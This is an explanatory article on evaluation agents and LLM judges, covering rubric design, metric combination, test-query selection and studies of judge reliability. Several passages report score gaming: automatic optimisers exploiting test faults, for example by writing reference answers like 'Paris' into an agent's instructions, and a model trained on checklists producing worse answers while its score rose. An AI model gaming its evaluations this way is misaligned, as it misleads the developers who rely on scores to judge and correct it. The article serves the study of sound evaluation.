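# Evaluation agents: scoring other agents on fixed metrics and test queries in order to improve them

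## What an evaluation agent does

An evaluation agent is an AI system that tests another AI system. It sends test queries to the other system, scores the answers on qualities a developer chose beforehand, such as relevance or accuracy, and reports the scores so the developer can improve that system. Accenture, Google, Microsoft and other large companies now offer tools that do some or all of this for businesses building their own agents.

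In this field, an *agent* is a language model with instructions and usually tools, such as web search or access to a database, that carries out tasks in one or more steps. The prompts, tools and code around the model make up its *harness*. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. A score therefore applies to one combination of the two, and a developer who swaps the model or rewrites a paragraph of the instructions has a new agent to test. The *utility agent* is the agent that does the user's work and whose answers the evaluation agent scores.

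A *metric* is a quality to score, such as accuracy. A *rubric* is the written instruction for scoring it, and a *scale* sets the range of scores, such as 1 to 5. A *sample query* is a test input, such as "What is the capital of France?", and a *reference answer*, or *ground truth*, is the answer the developer stores with the query as correct, in this case "Paris". The evaluation agent contains a *judge*, a language model that receives the query, the utility agent's answer, the rubric and any reference answer, and returns a score.

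If a test query asks for the capital of France, a few lines of code could check the answer for the word "Paris", without a judge model. But code can't assess whether an explanation of quantum computing is clear, and many requests to agents are closer to that. Judge models can assess such answers, though Anthropic notes that they cost more than code, can give different verdicts on different runs, and need calibration against human graders. Some judge models can also use tools, for instance to run code or look up a claim.

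An agent's final answer is only part of what it produces. Its *trajectory* is the full record of its steps, tool calls and outputs on a task, and the state of the world afterwards can differ from both. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but it has succeeded only if the database holds a reservation.

### A worked example: AI Refinery

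AI Refinery is Accenture's software kit for building multi-agent systems. According to Accenture's *AI Refinery Core Concepts*, the orchestrator routes each request to a suitable agent, utility agents do particular jobs such as research or writing, and super agents split complex tasks among other agents. The EvaluationSuperAgent is a super agent that tests other agents. Accenture added it in version 1.7.0 on 8 April 2025, according to the company's *Legacy Release Log*.

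The developer begins with a configuration file that names the agents to test and gives each its metrics and, optionally, its sample queries. The example in Accenture's *Evaluation Super Agent* is a search agent that answers questions from the web. It has five metrics, all on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Metric | What the judge has to assess |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance | Does the response answer the query directly? |
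| Coherence | Does it have a logical structure, and can a reader follow it? |
| Accuracy | Are the facts right? |
| Conciseness | Is it to the point, with no needless detail? |
| Source Quality | Are the cited sources credible and reliable? |

Each rubric in the file is a single sentence that doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4, so the judge has to decide that itself.

The file also contains two sample queries with reference answers. One asks for the capital of France ("Paris") and the other for the third president of the United States ("Thomas Jefferson"). The developer then runs a short script that uploads the file and sends a plain-English request to evaluate the search agent. The evaluator asks the search agent both questions and scores each answer on the five metrics. It returns the ten scores with written feedback explaining them, as Accenture's *Evaluation Super Agent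 Tutorial* describes.

A developer would learn little about a search agent from the ten scores these two questions produce. The reference answers help only in scoring accuracy, and a language model can answer both questions from memory, so an agent with a broken search tool could still get 5 for accuracy. Of the five metrics, only source quality relates to the searching. When Anthropic built web search tests for its own product, it put a question of this type ("who founded Apple?") among the queries that the model should answer *without* searching. Accenture's two queries are meant to show developers the format, and a real test would need harder ones.

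If a developer provides no sample queries, the evaluator generates test queries from the agent's description, which for the search agent is one sentence about answering users with information from the internet. Accenture recommends generated queries to developers who want a varied set without writing it by hand, do not know what to test, or want to avoid bias. Avoiding bias is the weakest of these reasons, because generation replaces the developer's biases with the language model's, and the model works only from the description, with no data on what real users ask.

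Reports come in two formats. The default, "summary", is a narrative with a detailed evaluation of each agent. The "tabular" format puts the results into JSON, a structured text format that other programs can process, and shortens long passages. The narrative is more useful for editing an agent, because a reader can't tell from a conciseness score of 2 which sentences to cut. The tabular format is better for tracking scores over many runs.

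The same file can hold several agents and any metric the developer defines. The tutorial adds an image generator, which is scored on visual quality, fidelity to the prompt, creativity and composition, without reference answers. It also shows a custom metric called "User Satisfaction", for which the judge estimates, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely a user is to be satisfied. No user takes part, so the score doesn't measure actual user satisfaction.

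### The loop, and the parts the developer must add

To improve an agent using its score, somebody has to decide whether to believe the score, change the agent, and find out whether the change helped. The steps below describe the whole loop and note how much of each step Accenture's documentation covers.

1. Write the metrics and rubrics. (Documented, with examples.)
2. Choose the sample queries and, where possible, their reference answers. (Documented, with generation as an alternative.)
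3. Check the judge's scores against those of people. (Up to the developer.)
4. Divide the queries into a *selection set*, whose scores decide which changes to keep, and a *held-out set*, which stays out of every such decision. (Up to the developer.)
5. Send the queries to the utility agent and collect its answers. (Documented.)
6. Score the answers and report the results. (Documented.)
7. Work out why scores are low and change the agent. (Up to the developer, though the report may contain recommendations.)
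8. Run the evaluation again and decide whether the new version is better. (The same script will run again; Accenture gives no rule for telling a gain from chance.)
9. Test the chosen version on the held-out set, release it, and keep watching it in use. (Up to the developer.)

Accenture's template of every option the EvaluationSuperAgent accepts has no field for choosing the judge model, scoring an answer more than once, or reserving some of the queries. The tutorial ends with a promise of "targeted improvements" but gives no procedure for making them. Accenture's index of the kit's documentation lists no page on any of this. It does list a page on self-reflection, a feature that lets an agent refine a single response but doesn't change the agent itself.

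Other vendors use much the same components. In Oracle's *Evaluate Agents*, an evaluation set consists of test questions, expected responses and the metrics to measure. IBM's *Evaluation Studio for Agentic AI applications* describes a cycle in which the developer evaluates an application, changes it and evaluates it again, then compares the versions after several rounds to find the best one.

### Where the design came from

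AgentEval was an early system of this type. Its developers presented it in *How to Assess Utility of LLM-powered Applications?*, a November 2023 blog post from AG2, an open-source framework for building agents. They argued that measuring only success or failure leaves out too much, since two agents may both solve a maths problem while one explains it far better. AgentEval therefore had one language model, the critic, propose criteria for a task after seeing examples of success and failure, and another, the quantifier, rate solutions on those criteria. In the terms above, the critic writes the metrics and the quantifier is the judge. The results of both varied from run to run, and the developers were planning a third component, the verifier, to address this.

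A first paper, *Towards better Human-Agent Alignment*, followed in February 2024. In May, Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues described the verifier in full in *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications* (2024). They tested the system on 120 competition maths problems of the hardest grade that three solvers, all running on GPT-4, had attempted. Solved problems mostly scored higher than failed ones on clarity, efficiency and completeness, but error analysis, the fourth criterion, did not distinguish them well.

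The verifier checks each criterion in two ways. First, it has the quantifier score the same solutions repeatedly (50 times in the experiments) and discards criteria whose scores vary too much. Then it damages the solutions and checks that the scores fall. For the maths problems, Arabzadeh and colleagues deleted a quarter of the sentences from the solutions, and the scores for clarity and completeness fell.

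Neither check needs human labels, so both are cheap to run. But they are better evidence of *reliability*, the agreement between repeated scorings of the same answer, than of *validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named for. In the paper's table of criteria, for example, "Completeness" is described in terms of the efficiency and elegance of code, the same words the blog post had used for "Code Efficiency". This is probably a copying error, but a criterion with the wrong description could pass both checks as long as its scores were steady and fell when sentences were removed. Arabzadeh and colleagues list the absence of human evaluation among the study's limitations. AG2 has since deprecated the AgentEval code and plans to remove it.

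The general idea has lasted longer than the program. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature on agents and describes 18 recurring designs, the last of which is the "agent evaluator". Developers define requirements, metrics and expected outputs for a scenario, and the evaluator finds or generates test cases. The developers then use the results to adjust the agent and upgrade the evaluator. Liu and colleagues list two drawbacks: good quantified rubrics are hard to design, and an evaluation can only be as good as its test cases. Their examples of the pattern in use, such as the UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect, are software toolkits rather than agents in any strong sense. To a degree, this is also true of the EvaluationSuperAgent, which follows a fixed workflow and uses language models for the writing and judging.

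In all these designs, a person changes the agent. Google's current products can automate that step too. The process in Google Cloud's *Agent evaluation* starts with test cases, recorded runs and scores, much as Accenture's does, but ends with an automatic step that proposes improvements and reruns the evaluation to verify the gain. Google Cloud's *Optimize agent prompts*, last updated in September 2026, calls this cycle a "Quality Flywheel". Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, an announcement from July 2026, also describes running the metrics on live traffic.

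Google's *Optimize agents* gives a toy example of the automatic step. An agent has instructions for checking whether a number is prime. Two of its three test cases ask about "bad" numbers, which the instructions don't mention, and the reference answers imply that primes are bad and other numbers are good. The *optimiser*, a program that proposes changes to an agent and chooses among them by score, infers this rule and adds it to the agent's instructions. The example names no separate validation set, so the software reuses the cases from which the optimiser learned, and the rule is not tested on a fresh case.

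### Three uses of a score

Developers put scores to three uses, and each demands more trust in the evaluator than the one before.

The most modest task of an evaluation agent is to describe another agent, for example by reporting that its answers are accurate but too long. These descriptions can be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of agent tasks. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With these faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Microsoft's *Optimize agent targets* warns that in the company's agent optimiser, every score comes out as zero, with no error message, if the developer has forgotten to deploy the judge model. But someone who reads the answers alongside the scores has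 a good chance of noticing faults like these, and a mistake does limited harm while the score is used only for description.

Comparing two versions requires more care, because the result usually decides which one goes to users. A judge that marks every answer one point too high will still put the versions in the right order, but errors that favour one version are dangerous. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes such a case from an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra. A newer model seemed clearly better than its predecessor at a database task. It tended to limit the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

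Using scores to steer an automatic search requires the most trust in them, because the search makes many comparisons in a row and nobody has to read the answers behind the scores. Microsoft's optimiser, still in limited preview, scores the current agent, generates new sets of instructions (four by default), scores each on the same queries and marks the best for deployment. Microsoft tells developers to treat gains below 0.03 as noise. A threshold gives some protection against chance but none against a fault in the test, because a search for higher scores will exploit the fault as readily as it will improve the agent. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". For example, a developer who tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. An optimiser given only the two sample queries in Accenture's example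 could get full marks for accuracy by writing "Paris" and "Thomas Jefferson" into the search agent's instructions.

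## Writing the metrics and rubrics

A set of metrics should start from the agent's purpose. The developer lists the requirements for a good answer, including what it must contain, what it must avoid and what format it needs, and then checks that at least one metric covers each one. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same check to find gaps in existing rubrics. In one example, the task is to write a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric gives points only for tone, grammar and spelling, so an email of any length with no subject line could get full marks.

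The rubrics for the search agent in the previous section have similar gaps. Accenture's source quality metric measures whether the cited sources are credible, but none of the five metrics measures whether those sources support what the agent wrote. An agent that cites a reputable newspaper for a claim the newspaper never made will lose points only if the judge happens to know the claim is false.

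Developers who can't list the requirements in advance can often find them by comparing answers. AG2 reports that in earlier research with Minecraft agents, people who saw two agents side by side came up with criteria, such as speed or natural movement, to explain which they preferred. AgentEval's critic uses a language model to come up with criteria in much the same way. AG2 recommends running it at least twice and picking the criteria that matter for the domain, which still requires the developer to know what matters.

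### What makes a metric valid

The first condition is that a metric covers the purpose, which it can fail to do even if it sounds relevant. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study in which scores for user trust predicted real conversion rates (the share of users who take the step a business wants), but scores for technical capability did not.

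Metrics should also be distinct, because overlapping metrics count the same fault twice. In Accenture's file, coherence requires a response to be "understandable" and conciseness requires it to be "clear", so a muddled answer loses points on both. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses a rubric with five criteria, but across 210 attempts by agents, the scores effectively measured only two or three separate things. Data integrity and correct execution, for instance, had a correlation of 0.74.

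Some of that overlap may be real, since an agent that mishandles data will often get the wrong result too. Some may be *halo*, a rater's tendency to let a general impression influence every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports halo in judge models that scored essays, though the typical judge showed less of it than either human rater on the two essay sets that allowed a direct comparison. Aich and colleagues suggest testing whether a criterion is redundant by removing it and seeing whether anything goes unscored.

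Finally, a metric should fall when the work gets worse. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on this with small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others stretched the claim beyond its evidence, such as by extending a result from one basin to all basins, so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators labelled the edits as harmless or harmful. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim sound more certain.

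A judge that gave every claim the same verdict would get 100% on the harmless edits, so stable scores alone are weak evidence that a metric works. AgentEval's verifier also checked that scores fell when answers were damaged, but the damage was far easier to notice than a missing "may". Developers can run a finer test by taking a good answer, damaging only the quality that the metric covers, and checking that this score falls while the others stay the same.

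### One score or a checklist

A *holistic* score is a single judgement of a quality, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy. For an *itemised* score, the judge answers yes-or-no questions about the quality, and a fixed rule turns the judge's answers into a number. The judge then decides only what is wrong with the agent's answer, whereas a holistic judge must also decide how much it matters. Itemising also lets the developer see which items the agent lost points on.

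Judges agree well on concrete items. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design software specifications, nine model judgements of the same yes-or-no item were unanimous in 86% of nearly 40,000 cases. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two judges scored 26 answers on four criteria, and agreed most on the most concrete criterion and hardly at all on the broadest, groundedness. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that agreement also depends on what is being rated. On a scale from 0 to 5, panels of models were about as consistent as panels of people when rating how similar two sentences were, but much less consistent than people when rating summaries (0.57 for models and 0.93 for people, where 1 is perfect).

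These comparisons mix different tasks, and direct tests of the two formats show a less clear advantage for itemised rubrics. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested both formats on essays and on instruction following. Itemising didn't reliably improve agreement with human scores. Adding examples of good, middling and poor work tended to improve it and complex criteria tended to reduce it, though the effect depended on the judge. For one essay task, a rubric with examples and added context brought GPT-4o closer to the human scores on all five traits but moved Llama 3.1 further away on three.

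### A comparison on a working agent

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, compared the two formats on SharpInsight, a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that their team runs. The agent gives normal chat answers, short "simple" answers and long "deep" reports. After removing an internal test account and clicks on suggested prompts, which made up 16.1% of the raw data, they had 8,537 turns from 1,136 users. Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of 107 sessions (267 turns), with extra weight on difficult ones, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same sample independently.

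Their measurement model, slightly simplified, is:

score = performance + rater bias + noise

Bias is a rater's consistent tendency, such as leniency, and noise is unpredictable variation in the rater's scores. High scores from a single rater could mean that the agent is strong or that the rater is lenient, so Ren and Ahn require several calibrated raters. Adding a second rater with the same bias doesn't solve this problem.

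The two models answered eight yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether it did the task, followed the user's constraints, reached a conclusion and avoided contradicting itself. Code then scored each answer as the share of applicable questions it passed, or zero if the agent failed to deliver an answer. Code also labelled each session as smooth, struggled, blocked or unknown, based on events such as a user repeating a request or giving up. For comparison, the models also directly scored the answers from 1 to 5 and labelled the sessions.

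| | Direct judgement by the models | Items combined by code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer quality (intraclass correlation) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Session outcome (kappa) | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from the raters or noise. *Kappa* measures how often two raters choose the same label, after allowing for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If two raters agree on 90% of cases and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.8.

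The checklist was slightly more reliable for answers and much more reliable for sessions. The way Ren and Ahn chose the items probably inflates both results. They dropped any item on which the two models' kappa was below 0.60, then measured agreement on the same sessions with the remaining items. They did not filter the direct scores this way. Two of the events behind the session labels, context repair and session termination, had kappas of 0.596 and 0.599 and passed only because of rounding.

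Dropping items also changed what the score covers. The quality score no longer includes "follows constraints" or "covers all parts". "Overclaiming" was dropped from a separate set of conduct checks after Opus flagged it 53 times and Sonnet 15. Failing any of these three checks is serious in a business report. In the normal and simple modes, the two dropped quality items also had the lowest pass rates of the eight quality items, so leaving them out raised the agent's score.

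Some evidence supports dropping such items. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and people ranked research studies. When the checklist contained only items on which the two usually agreed, the rankings matched fairly well (correlations from 0.58 to 0.93). With low-agreement items, some correlations were near zero or negative. But each dropped item leaves a gap until someone writes a better one, and Ren and Ahn describe their removals as pending a new definition.

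Ren and Ahn's audit found a worse fault in the evidence given to the judges. To save money, the first pass kept only the beginning and end of long answers, so the judges saw a median of about 6% of a deep report's text. When they read 20 of these reports in full, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share of reports free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%. The contradiction item had passed the agreement test because both judges had read the same fragments. Ren and Ahn have no human-labelled answers to compare with the new verdicts, so the true share may be higher than 5%.

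Another metric, the share of users who returned within seven days, was higher after the agent failed (79.1%) than after it succeeded (60.4%), partly because users had to repeat failed requests. Ren and Ahn caught this with a rule that no metric may improve when an earlier stage of the work gets worse. Once they excluded repeated requests, the share was 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success, with overlapping margins of error. They acknowledge that part of the reversal comes from the new definition. They also had to rewrite a keyword rule for "human", because 87% of its matches were the Chinese term for AI, which begins with the same two characters.

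Opus and Sonnet are both Anthropic models and may share blind spots, and Ren and Ahn's own method calls for judges from different families. They say that agreement between models doesn't establish correctness. It shows reliability, but reliable scores can be invalid, as they were for the clipped reports. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a reliability figure depends partly on the answers in the sample. Almost any judge looks consistent on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers. Ren and Ahn's sample contains many difficult sessions, so 0.86 may not hold for ordinary ones, though both it and the 0.81 figure come from the same answers.

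### Combining the metrics

Suppose a developer edits the search agent's instructions to make its writing smoother, and the judge scores the agent's answer to one query before and after the edit.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 3 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 |
| Conciseness | 3 | 5 |
| Source quality | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3.8** | **4.2** |
| **Average with accuracy counted twice** | **4.0** | **4.0** |
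| **Average, set to 0 if accuracy is below 4** | **3.8** | **0** |

The unweighted average rises even though the answer is less accurate, because two style metrics each went up by as much as accuracy went down. Doubling accuracy's weight would only leave the average unchanged, so accuracy needs more than twice the weight of each other metric for the average to fall. If a third style metric rose by the same amount, accuracy would need more than three times the weight.

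Experts don't always choose weights well. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with ratings of how essential each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. The ratings came from a language model prompted to act as five expert personas, so these mismatches may partly reflect how the model ranks criteria. On average across the rubrics, a response could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion, meet all the others, and still get 95% of the full score.

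*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training a model to raise a weighted sum can make its answers worse. Training on medical checklists raised a small model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Grouping the same checklist items, so that each group counted only if every item in it passed, recovered about a third of the loss. Reinforcement learning optimizes a score more aggressively than a developer editing prompts does, but in both cases a weighted sum lets passes on some items offset failures on others.

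A *gate* sets the total score to zero when an essential requirement fails. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses one for programs that control cutting machines. A program that would make the tool collide scores zero, however closely the finished part resembles the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly more lenient rule, which gives zero if one essential criterion fails or two are only partly met.

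Gates also have drawbacks. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, rejects a strict gate because it often fails to reward partial progress. Its formula gives proportional credit for the critical checks and limits the penalty for failing the others. A gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right about each item 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer has only a 77% chance of passing a five-item gate.

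Gates should apply to each answer before any averaging across queries. An agent that gets 80 answers right (accuracy 5) and 20 badly wrong (accuracy 1) has an average accuracy of 4.2, so it would pass a gate that required an average of 4.

Ren and Ahn report the components side by side instead of combining them into one score. This hides the least information and is probably best when a person reads the results. An optimiser still needs a rule for choosing between a more accurate version and a clearer one. A reasonable rule for the search agent is to reject any version that gives more wrong answers and compare the rest on style.

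### Rewriting the accuracy rubric

Accenture's accuracy rubric is "Evaluate if the response provides factually correct information." Aich and colleagues would call this ungrounded because the judge must verify facts without a given source or procedure, and so has to decide which facts to check and where.

A better rubric can pair a query, such as "Which version of AI Refinery introduced the EvaluationSuperAgent, and when did Accenture release it?", with a reference answer, "Version 1.7.0, on 8 April 2025".

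| Item | How the judge decides |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The answer contains every fact in the reference answer. | It must give the version and the full date, in any format. "April 2025" fails. |
| 2. Nothing in the answer contradicts the reference answer. | One contradiction fails, even if the correct fact also appears. |
| 3. The cited pages support the answer's other factual claims. | Check the first three such claims. A claim with no citation fails. |
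| 4. The answer is no more certain or general than its sources. | Look for lost qualifications such as "may", "about" or "in one study". |
| 5. If the search found nothing, or found pages that disagree, the agent tells the user. | Otherwise, mark as not applicable. |

The answer counts as accurate only if it passes items 1 and 2. The developer reports the pass rates for the other three separately.

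Items 1 and 2 catch different faults, as Zhang (2026) found in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. One prompt had the judge list the claims in the answer and check each against the reference. Another had it list the claims in the reference and look for each in the answer. On questions with several correct parts, GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of incomplete answers with the first prompt and 87% with the second. The gap may be smaller for real omissions, because the incomplete answers contained exactly half of the reference's parts, which suits the second method. For answers that repeated common misconceptions, checking the answer's own claims worked at least as well as a holistic rubric. A prompt that required both lists did worse on the incomplete answers than listing the reference's claims alone, so it may be better to give the judge items 1 and 2 separately.

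Item 3 works only if the judge can read the cited pages. Item 4 is the least dependable because the judges Chen and colleagues tested often missed added certainty. It needs examples and probably shouldn't be part of the gate.

The developer can then test the rubric by editing a correct answer. Changing 1.7.0 to 1.8.0 should make the answer fail items 1 and 2, deleting the date should make it fail only item 1, and rewording the sentence should not affect its score.

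### Learning a rubric from known outcomes

If a developer already knows which runs succeeded, software can revise the rubric automatically. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) do this with RubricForge, described in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. RubricForge aims to reduce *false passes*, in which the judge passes a run that failed. The researchers argue that a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while failing a good run only requires a retry.

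RubricForge starts with a generic rubric, which a judge uses to pass or fail runs with known outcomes. A language model then reads the runs the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. RubricForge keeps the version whose verdicts best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs. The judge then applies this fixed rubric to new runs without access to their outcomes.

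Quinn and colleagues tested the method on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which a program checks the final state of a database. The resulting rubric has five criteria: authenticating the user, verifying the order, fulfilling the request with the user's confirmation, using tools without errors, and communicating clearly. In one run, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge passed this run under the generic rubric and failed it under the new one. However, it attributed the failure mainly to authentication, so its explanation was less accurate than its verdict.

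| 62 test runs (10 successes, 52 failures) | Generic rubric | RubricForge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed runs that the judge passed | 9 | 6 |
| Successful runs that the judge passed | 2 | 2 |
| Verdicts that were correct | 73% | 77% |

On τ-bench, false passes fell by a third, from 9 to 6, although Quinn and colleagues describe the new rate as "roughly half". The overall improvement in correct verdicts isn't statistically significant (p = 0.248). On WebShop, a set of simulated shopping tasks, false passes only fell from 23 to 22 of 47. The new rubric ranked the WebShop results somewhat better, but its scores were further from the true ones. When Quinn and colleagues removed each τ-bench criterion in turn, only removing "request fulfilment" increased false passes, from 6 to 7, and removing three of the others didn't change the count.

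The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the gain might be larger or smaller with a stronger one. With either rubric, it failed eight of the ten successful runs, so an optimiser that relied on it would discard most of the successful runs. A low false-pass rate also doesn't show that a judge can tell good runs from bad ones. A judge that failed every run would have no false passes, and 84% of its verdicts on this test would be correct.

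## Choosing the test queries

An evaluation agent can only score behavior that the test queries elicit. The query set should therefore match the mix of requests that users send. It should also include cases where failure is rare but serious, and requests that the tested agent should refuse or hand over to a person.

Real requests tend to cluster on a few subjects, and many have no simple answer. To test a chatbot before its launch, Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, asked students at a Warsaw university faculty what they had recently needed to know. Of the 322 questions, 49% had no single page that answered them, because they depended on live or personal information or were too vague. For these, the chatbot should refuse, ask for details or refer the student to staff. A quarter of the remaining questions needed the academic calendar page.

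Rare failures hardly appear in a random sample of traffic. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the judges at MagicSchool, a maker of AI tools for schools, flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. A second judge confirmed only 6% of them, or about one confirmed failure per 300 checks. To make sure its judges could still catch severe failures, the team built 570 artificial examples and had people review each one. Developers can likewise write test queries that are likely to provoke the most serious mistakes.

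Adding many rare cases distorts the average, though. Suppose an agent handles 90% of 80 common requests and 60% of 40 rare ones. Its average on the test set is 80%, but if rare requests make up 2% of real traffic, it succeeds on 89.4% of what users ask. It is best to report the two groups separately.

### Queries from experts and logs

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which can be found in the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks the team already does by hand. Experts are a good source of rare cases and queries the agent should refuse, because they know which mistakes are serious. They are worse at predicting how often users will ask about something, or how few words they will use.

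Logged requests have realistic wording and a realistic mix of request types. But there are none before launch, and afterwards they come only from people who use the agent, who may have stopped asking for things it does badly. Cleaning the logs can also remove difficult cases. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used real questions from two company assistants, but for at least one assistant an expert first removed questions that weren't relevant and sensible, and the study covered only answerable questions.

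Even a good set of real requests can miss defects. *SenWorld* (2026) describes a smartphone assistant that had passed a test made from real users' requests. The assistant then failed eight of 717 cases generated from a simulated phone's contents. Most of the failures were on queries that identified a record by whether the user had sent or received it, or by the user's relationship to the contact.

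Before launch, developers can ask intended users for queries. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100, though they note that people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

### Do generated queries avoid bias?

Accenture's claim that generated queries help avoid bias has some merit, since developers may unconsciously choose questions their agent handles well. But a generator that is given only the agent's description produces queries that test what the developer said the agent does. If a shop describes its support agent as handling orders and returns, the generator is unlikely to produce a query about a stolen account. The generator in Google Cloud's product also uses the agent's instructions and tool definitions, so it can test more of the agent, but the developer wrote those too.

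Studies that compare generated queries with real ones have found consistent biases. Kucia and Gawlik used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate questions from the faculty's documents and compared them with the students' questions:

| | Generated | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share of questions in the three most common categories | 37% | 59% |
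| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Right page among the top five search results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last two rows leave out the student questions that no single page could answer. Generating more questions would not have closed the gap, because a random sample of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full generated set. Even the full set had no questions in the students' "academic calendar" category.

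The generated questions also favoured the slowest of three search configurations, which found the right page 90% of the time, against 85% for the runner-up. On the student questions, the slowest scored 53% and the runner-up 55%. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as an inverted ranking, but the two differed by only three questions, so it's safer to conclude that the slower search gained nothing. The student questions were also a weak test of searching, because a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 55%.

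Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, found a similar problem at the Danish National Encyclopedia. They tested a compute-intensive search method in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer and then looks for similar documents. Compared with a search that uses less compute, it found sources for 33 percentage points more of the generated keyword queries, but only 14 points more of the real ones. This gap appeared even though a model had rewritten the generated queries as short keyword searches to imitate the style of real queries.

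How much these biases matter depends on what the developer is comparing. Van Elburg and colleagues ranked systems on generated questions and on human ones. The two rankings mostly agreed when the systems differed in their search settings, but often disagreed, and sometimes reversed, when the systems used different language models. This evidence is limited because each ranking had only four or five systems. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found that queries written by GPT-4 favoured search systems built on GPT models, although the overall rankings changed less than the scores did. The test had just 31 generated queries. In *AgentSearchBench* (2026), which tests methods of finding a suitable agent for a task, generated and realistic queries ranked the methods similarly, but the realistic ones were harder.

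Generated queries are therefore useful for checking breadth and comparing search settings, but they are unreliable for estimating how well an agent serves its users or for choosing its model, especially if a model from the same family wrote them. Queries generated from a one-sentence description may be even less realistic than those in the Warsaw, Danish and van Elburg studies, where the generators had whole documents to work from.

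*PQR* (2026) presents a method for generating realistic queries that make question-answering agents fail. Its panel of three judge models agreed with e-commerce experts only 77% of the time, so a person should review each supposed failure before adding the query to a test set.

### Situations created during the test

Some behaviour appears only in particular circumstances. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, evaluated characters in a life-simulation game on 32 criteria, such as how they respond to a broken promise. An ordinary session may not contain one, so the evaluator joins the game as a member of the same five-person family and creates the situation itself. For each criterion, it repeats four steps:

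1. **Inspect.** It reads the scene, the characters' relationships and recent events.
2. **Plan.** It chooses a situation to create and decides what would count as a pass or a fail.
3. **Run.** It acts out the situation through the game's normal dialogue and actions, and records what the other character says and does.
4. **Decide.** It returns "pass", "fail" or "insufficient evidence", then stops or tries another situation.

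Before the evaluator speaks or acts, a separate model call checks that it won't give away the desired behaviour. For example, to test how a character handles danger, the evaluator can say that a child is reaching for a kitchen knife, but it can't tell the child to stop, because that is what the character being tested should do.

Ryu and colleagues compared this evaluator with two judges that used the same model and scoring rules but had only logs of ordinary sessions. One judge read the logs, and the other could search them.

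| | Reads the log | Searches the log | Creates situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases with a pass or fail verdict | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Agreement with human labels | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Agreement on conflict criteria | 17% | 17% | 96% |
| Agreement on memory criteria | 0% | 14% | 33% |

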